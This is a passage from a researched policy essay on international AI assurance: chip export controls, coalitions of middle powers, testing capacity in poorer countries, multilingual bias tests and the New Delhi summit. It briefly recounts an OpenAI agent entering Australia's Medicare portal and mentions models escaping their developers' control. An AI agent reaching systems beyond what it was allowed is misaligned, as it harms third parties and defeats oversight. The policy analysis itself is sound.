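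A test before publication would close most of this gap. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Righetti that evaluations are more useful for clearing models than for showing that they are dangerous. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about pathogens is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can may still be of little practical help. Developers could therefore use fairly cheap tests to clear weak models quickly, and reviewers could concentrate on the rest. This works only if the tests reveal everything a model can do, including what it could do if someone else trained it further.

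Non-frontier countries have a serious reason to resist such a rule. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the difficult choice many of them face between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need a foreign company's permission, so every delay or refusal would take away some of its independence. A rule that required tests only for models from smaller countries would be indefensible. Applying the same tests to American and Chinese open-weight models would be fairer but could still leave importers with less choice.

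Australia was the harmed country when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal. All four approaches assign duties mainly according to what a country does, so they offer little to a country that has only suffered the consequences. Such a country needs the right to be notified promptly, to have its questions answered and perhaps to request an inspection. It should have these rights even if it has not joined the agreement. Under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, written after Chernobyl, a party must notify any state that an accident may physically affect. Frontier governments might worry that others would use these rights to look for secrets. They could reasonably ask for logs or similar evidence of harm before answering detailed questions.

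Judging by these cases, a combination of approaches looks better than any single one. Thresholds suit training runs, a duty shared by all countries suits incident reports and tests before publication, and later deadlines suit the offices and laboratories that poorer countries would have to set up. A list of named countries does worst, because countries can change roles faster than diplomats can amend a treaty.

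### Dividing countries by access to chips

The United States already divides countries in a different way, by controlling the supply of chips. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They mainly mean the chips, materials and knowledge behind AI, and the ports, networks and power supplies that support the industry. The five proposed topics for their planned working groups include supply chains and security.

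The declaration contains no duty to test a model or share the results. It came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 with the stated aim of reducing "coercive dependencies" on suppliers, as VOA reports. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the initiative had 24 member countries by the following summer, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

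The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department released a binding rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains its two main parts. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if monthly reports are in order. About 40 countries already had licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

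Signatories of the declaration got no general exemption. Singapore is one of the five countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals involving only pre-approved entities, and will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that do not already have approval. So three of the nine countries that had just agreed with the United States to protect the supply chain faced new restrictions on their own access to it.

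The limit for data centres serving Chinese companies equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Splitting a run among small sites would not avoid the limit, which also applies to linked data centres that share work. But analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* point out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States.

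The rule's effect on host countries is its most useful part for an assurance provision. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, says in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that "knowing your customer becomes a condition of access to the hardware". A host government would need the same information about customers to stop an unreviewed run. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Singapore's prime minister has offered to help American officials make checks in Singapore, as the country did when they inspected the data-centre company Megaspeed in 2025. Hosts can evidently accept registers and foreign inspectors quite quickly if they would otherwise lose their supply of chips.

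However, the rule provides no assurance about safety. Licences for the five countries depend on American national security and foreign policy, the quality of a country's export controls, and its cooperation with American enforcement. None of these criteria concerns how a developer tests its models, so a careful developer gets no advantage, and an American company can put chips in Malaysia without a safety case.

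China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China has a lot at stake. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China's objection could still be valid, since the rule can restrict a deal between a Malaysian data centre owner and a Chinese tenant in which no American company takes part. The American reply is that the seller of a sensitive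 technology may set conditions on its use.

The dispute also affects the talks on AI safety. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting three days later did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An analyst in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* thinks the rule could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip". If so, the United States could offer access to chips in return for verified reviews, much like Belfield's bargain. It has not made such an offer, which would be hard to defend in Washington because the controls are meant to keep China behind.

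### Acting without the frontier countries

Non-frontier countries could also start without waiting for the United States and China. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (Emerson, 2026) discusses Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's call in January 2026 for democratic middle powers to work together, which was about the world order in general. In June, AI policy specialists at a meeting in Ottawa applied a similar idea to AI safety rules, and some wanted Canada to lead (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, 2026). An anonymous policy advocate told BetaKit there was concern that the American government was not "a reliable, good-faith actor".

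Members of a coalition could adopt the example clause among themselves and refuse to host unreviewed runs. That would remove some places where developers could avoid review, but it would put little pressure on frontier developers, because all the non-frontier countries together have only about 10 percent of the world's AI clusters.

Buyers have more influence. India and Brazil alone account for more than a fifth of visitors to ChatGPT, and a coalition could bar public bodies from buying models whose safety cases had not been reviewed. Brookings warns that no coalition can match American spending on AI, which included nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025. It advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost. The advice is about their own AI industries, but it also suits assurance, because a hospital or grid operator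 can insist on evidence from a supplier more easily than a consumer using a free chatbot can.

Chip suppliers could exert the most pressure. MIRI argues that a halt to superintelligence development could work without worldwide adoption if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Belfield imagines American allies starting a joint AI project if the United States excluded them from its own, combining the Dutch and East Asian chip industries, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks this possibility might at least persuade the Americans to include them, but doubts that East Asian countries could risk losing American protection. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia have also just signed the American declaration, so a separate coalition would have to persuade them that joining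 was worth the friction with the United States.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that scholars have no settled definition of a middle power, so it is unclear which countries to invite. Countries' roles would be a better basis for invitations than that label. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and Malaysia could do more to enforce the example clause than a larger group of rich democracies without them.

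### Cartels and safe havens

If a group of suppliers decides who may buy advanced chips in the name of safety, it will look like a cartel to the countries it turns away. The November rule gives those countries some evidence for this view. The brokerage CGS International expects the rule to benefit large American cloud companies, The Business Times reports. An adviser to AI companies told CNA that those affected would include telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, while customers of American cloud providers would be less affected. In the bank CIMB's worst case, Malaysia's growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

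A related charge is lock-in, meaning that today's leaders will write rules that keep them in the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, would make the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council. Others with significant power or influence over AI could join later. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that these two countries' participation matters most and that a small council can react faster. The two countries would also accept the same ban as everyone else. But the halt might last for decades, and they would have the main say in when everyone could resume.

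Supporters of strict rules have the opposite worry, that a country outside an agreement benefits from the restraint of others and can sell computing power to developers who want to avoid review. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and expects members to stop selling it chips because a haven would undercut both their security and their businesses. If members expected havens to flourish anyway, they would have less reason to restrain their own companies.

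The danger of havens seems real but fairly limited, because only a country with tens of thousands of advanced chips could host a run above the threshold in the example clause. A newcomer would have to get those chips from a handful of suppliers or smuggle them. An agreement therefore needs strict commitments from frontier countries, chip suppliers and large hosts, but not from all 193 members of the United Nations. Withholding chips from a large host that refuses to stop unreviewed runs seems justified, but refusing a few hundred chips to a university in a country with no large data centre would add very little safety and would strengthen accusations that the agreement is a cartel.

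Two tests help to distinguish a safety condition from a commercial one: whether the suppliers' own companies have to meet it, and whether a country that meets it gets the chips without further bargaining. The November rule fails both, because it treats American companies more leniently and officials decide other applications case by case. Belfield's agreement does better on the second test, since a country that the agency found compliant could buy chips. Whether it passes the first would depend on whether the agency could rule against the United States. That is more likely if both the countries that buy chips and those that sell them have votes in the agency.

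## What non-frontier countries would need in order to take part

Under an agreement, a country that builds no frontier models would have to meet its own duties and judge the assurances that other countries give it. Its vote in the agency would be useful only if its officials could judge the reports they were voting on.

A country that only uses AI would have light duties, though the Medicare case showed that even passing on a warning takes practice. A country whose developers publish open-weight models would also have to test those models. According to Dias, testing a medium-sized or large model takes at least four to eight powerful chips.

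Judging assurances is harder. If the American government certifies a model that Kenyan hospitals want to use, Kenyan officials have to work out whether the tests covered Kiswahili and patients like Kenya's, and whether to believe the results.

### The assurance divide

Dias wrote her February 2026 brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. The brief draws on desk research, consultations with the organisation's working group on assurance, and interviews with 20 practitioners working in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Twenty people are too few to represent three regions, and people who assess AI for a living have an interest in seeing more assessment. But most of the brief's figures come from other published work.

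Oxford researchers counted 33 countries with data centres able to train or run AI. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 24 of them have hardware for training and nine can only run models. Brazil is the only country on the list in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The researchers looked at the websites of nine cloud providers, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so they could have missed private and university clusters. Testers can rent chips abroad, but some countries' data protection laws restrict sending personal data across borders.

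To show what testing costs, Dias cites HELM, a broad 2022 evaluation from Stanford University that measured seven qualities, such as accuracy and toxicity, in 30 models. It required $38,001 in access fees for closed models and about 19,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) for open ones, which would take eight chips about 100 days. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen dramatically. One coding benchmark costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, and tests of agents can cost much more.

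India initially allotted roughly $2 million to AI trust and safety and Brazil roughly $7 million, a fraction of what the richest countries' institutes receive. HELM's fees would take about 2 percent of India's sum, so fees alone would not stop a country like India from taking part. Staff are a bigger problem, because $2 million would pay for only four senior engineers for a year at the $500,000 each may earn at a frontier developer. Poorer countries have more basic shortages, and Dias reports that only 38 percent of Africans had a stable internet connection in 2024.

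### Why a good result in English may not carry over

BBQ, the bias test with no category for caste, gives a model a description of a situation and a question that the description may not answer. In one example, two friends of different nationalities are at a concert when a bomb explodes, and the question is which of them planted it. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks one is probably relying on a stereotype.

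Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) rebuilt the BBQ test for India as *BharatBBQ*. They collected stereotypes from earlier research and 241 responses to a public survey, then looked for reliable sources to confirm that each was common in India. They kept 164 of BBQ's question templates unchanged, adapted 20 and removed 16, including one about the stereotype of Jewish greed, which has little presence in India. They also left out race and wrote 139 new templates, 25 of them on caste, so 43 percent of the Indian test's templates had no counterpart in the original. They then translated everything into seven Indian languages, and human annotators corrected doubtful translations. The final test has nearly 393,000 examples.

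The content of the questions made a difference even without translation. On a scale where zero means no preference for the stereotype, a small version of Meta's Llama scored 0.11 for disability bias on the original test and 0.33 on the Indian one, both in English. Sarvam, an Indian model, showed almost no bias on some of the original questions but showed bias on the Indian ones. Tomar and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original test. The models were also generally less accurate in Indian languages. All of them were small, so the results don't show how a frontier model would do, but passing the original test is weak evidence that a model is unbiased in an Indian context.

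The problem extends beyond bias. In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, for failures such as breaching privacy and helping with violent crime. According to Dias, the participants concluded that safeguards were weaker outside English and that automatic translation of the test data was not good enough.

This should worry frontier countries too, because someone anywhere who wants help with a weapon can ask in whichever language the safeguards handle worst. A safety case that relies on English tests therefore has a gap that Telugu or Kiswahili speakers are well placed to find, so their countries can help with testing as well as make requests of frontier countries.

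### Five remedies and what each leaves

| Remedy | Main cost | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accept another country's certificate | A few officials who can read it | On that country's honesty and its choice of tests |
| Share a regional or pooled institute | Joint staff and computers | On the host, and on members agreeing what to test |
| Guarantee access to models and compute | Chips for the testers, some exposure for the developers | On the companies that run the models and data centres |
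| Fund training | Courses and, above all, salaries | On donors, and on trained people staying |
| Give seats on the Verifier's board | Diplomats' time | On the staff who write the reports |

Accepting foreign certificates is the cheapest option but the easiest to get wrong, as happened to countries that relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, recommends mutual recognition of regional testing tools, so that Singapore, for example, would also accept Kenyan test results. Without that reciprocity, importing countries would rely on exporters' tests and have no say in them. Vukosi Marivate, who works on African language technology, similarly warned that Singapore's idea of testing once and complying everywhere could overlook local languages and the limited capacity of local policymakers,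 according to a session summary in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). A reasonable compromise would be to accept foreign certificates for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as knowledge of pathogens, and to add local tests for the rest.

A pooled institute could run those local tests, dividing the work as the safety institutes did in their exercise on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how Singapore ran most of the tests on its own software and sent the other participants guides for marking the answers, and how each participant then analysed the results in its own language. Under this arrangement, a country could contribute a few good linguists without supplying any chips. If ten countries each put in as much as India allotted, they would have $20 million, more than half of what Canada announced for its institute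 over five years.

However, the members would have to agree on priorities. Dias reports that fraud is among the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry about environmental damage and control over indigenous languages. Others may also end up testing on behalf of countries outside the group. The ten-language exercise covered Telugu and Farsi, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists neither India nor Iran as a participant.

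Countries can also save money by sharing results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a public repository of evaluation results and estimates that repeating the runs in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A ministry can look up results there for free, but only for evaluations that others chose to run.

Testers would still need access to models. Independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. An agreement could give accredited testers in every member country a right of access. With the confidential computing described earlier, an Indian institute could test an unreleased American model on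 secret questions about caste without either side revealing anything but the result.

Eight H100s for such an institute would cost about $240,000 at the price used earlier. Owning chips or hosting a data centre does not end the dependence, however. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates that American companies operate 48 percent, by investment value, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, which could bring those projects under American law. Testers have the most freedom with open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw access to a downloaded copy.

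Training can start with short courses, such as the two-day and four-day ones that AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, has given Indonesian officials. These may be enough to teach someone to read a certificate critically, but not to run an evaluation. People who can run evaluations can earn far more abroad, and many leave. Donors could reduce these departures by paying salaries for several years instead of funding only courses, but the institute would then depend on their renewing the grant. The United Nations is setting up a Global Fund for AI to help countries reach a minimum of skills, computing power and data, and Dias wants assurance to be a core part of it. Cai and Guan similarly propose a multilateral financing window.

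Representation is very uneven. A 2024 UN survey of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. A few seats on a council would not change this much. Suppose the Verifier had a council of 15, with five permanent members and ten seats rotating equally among the other 188 UN members. With two-year terms, each country would serve about once in 38 years. Regional seats would work better, if the countries in a region can agree on who speaks for them.

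Cai and Guan argue that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", since adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy. They are right that a delegate who cannot evaluate a model has to trust somebody who can. But even a country with good evaluators needs a seat to have a say in which tests count. If money is short, a pooled institute with guaranteed access seems the best place to start, because its staff could also advise whoever holds the region's seat.

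### Whether assurance slows adoption

Many governments in developing countries want AI quickly, for growth and public services, and see regulation as an obstacle. In the poorest countries, hunger and ethnic violence take priority. Dias calls it a misconception that assurance hinders adoption. She argues that assurance gives people who distrust AI a good reason to use it and serves as a warning to those who trust it too much.

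Testing takes time, though, and people can die because of the delay. Suppose that testing a cancer-screening tool for three months means 120 cancers go undetected, and that a hidden flaw would make the tool miss 600 over its lifetime. If the test would find the flaw and the developer could fix it, testing leads to fewer missed cancers on average when the chance of a flaw is above 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* reports that cancer-detection systems trained on data from rich countries do misdiagnose patients in poorer ones, whose skin tones and diseases the data left out.

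The same calculation would rarely justify three months of tests for a chatbot that answers questions about bus times. Dias recommends concentrating scarce resources on critical uses such as health care, energy and finance. Where technical tests are too difficult, a government can at least check whether the supplier follows sound procedures. Checking procedures is cheaper but provides little evidence about how the model will behave.

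Some governments may also hold back for fear of retaliation. The European Union's AI Act provoked threats of American tariffs, and a country that relies on foreign aid would be less able than the EU to withstand such pressure. An international agreement would help because a small country that asked an American company for test results would be using a right that the American government had already accepted.

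### What the India summit produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the summits began at Bletchley Park with the existential risks of frontier AI and had since moved to its real-world impact. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China and many that had no part in the earlier summits, such as Bhutan, Fiji and Suriname.

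The New Delhi Declaration's provision on assurance recognises a "voluntary and non-binding" Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt. This could save a new institute months of work, but it provides no staff, chips or access to closed models. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

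AI companies made separate promises, including one to evaluate their models in multiple languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first commitment of its kind. It is not binding either, but an agreement could make it so by requiring every safety case to include tests in several languages chosen by the pooled institutes.

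Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* criticizes how the official texts were drafted, arguing that civil society groups need a place in the negotiations between governments as well as on discussion panels.

### Catastrophic risks and local harms

The example clause covers catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Many governments put other harms first. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that for most countries AI's effects will depend on how it becomes part of their institutions, not on what it could theoretically do in a laboratory. A government with this view may see little reason to assign its few experts to a treaty about training runs abroad.

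A non-frontier country would still have an interest in such a treaty, because a pathogen made with a model's help would cross borders, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. But if frontier countries do nothing about the harms that worry other countries most, they can't expect those countries to refuse data centre contracts or delay useful models because of a danger they rank second.

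It would be a mistake to cover both large training runs and local fairness in one review. Reviewers can examine the plans for a large training run before it starts, and only a few companies carry out such runs. But caste bias in a loan system may depend on how a bank in Mumbai has adapted the model, so somebody has to test the finished system there. If the reviewers of a training run also had to rule on fairness in every country, the review might never end, and a rival government would have many more grounds to obstruct it.

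One agreement could still serve both purposes if it kept the standards separate but shared the resources for testing. The parties would set common rules for catastrophic risks, and each country would decide how much bias or fraud to tolerate. Both kinds of test need trained evaluators, access to models and timely incident reports, so the same pooled institutes could do much of the testing. Frontier countries would get tests in languages their own institutes can't cover, and other countries would be able to check the AI systems they buy.

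Under this bargain, frontier countries might accept the rules on training runs and then neglect the funding, much as the nuclear powers have kept their weapons. Negotiators could require the first payments before the other countries' duties begin. A pooled institute with $20 million would cost about 2 percent as much as the chips for a single 100-day run at the threshold in the example clause, so frontier countries would find it hard to justify refusing to pay because of the cost.
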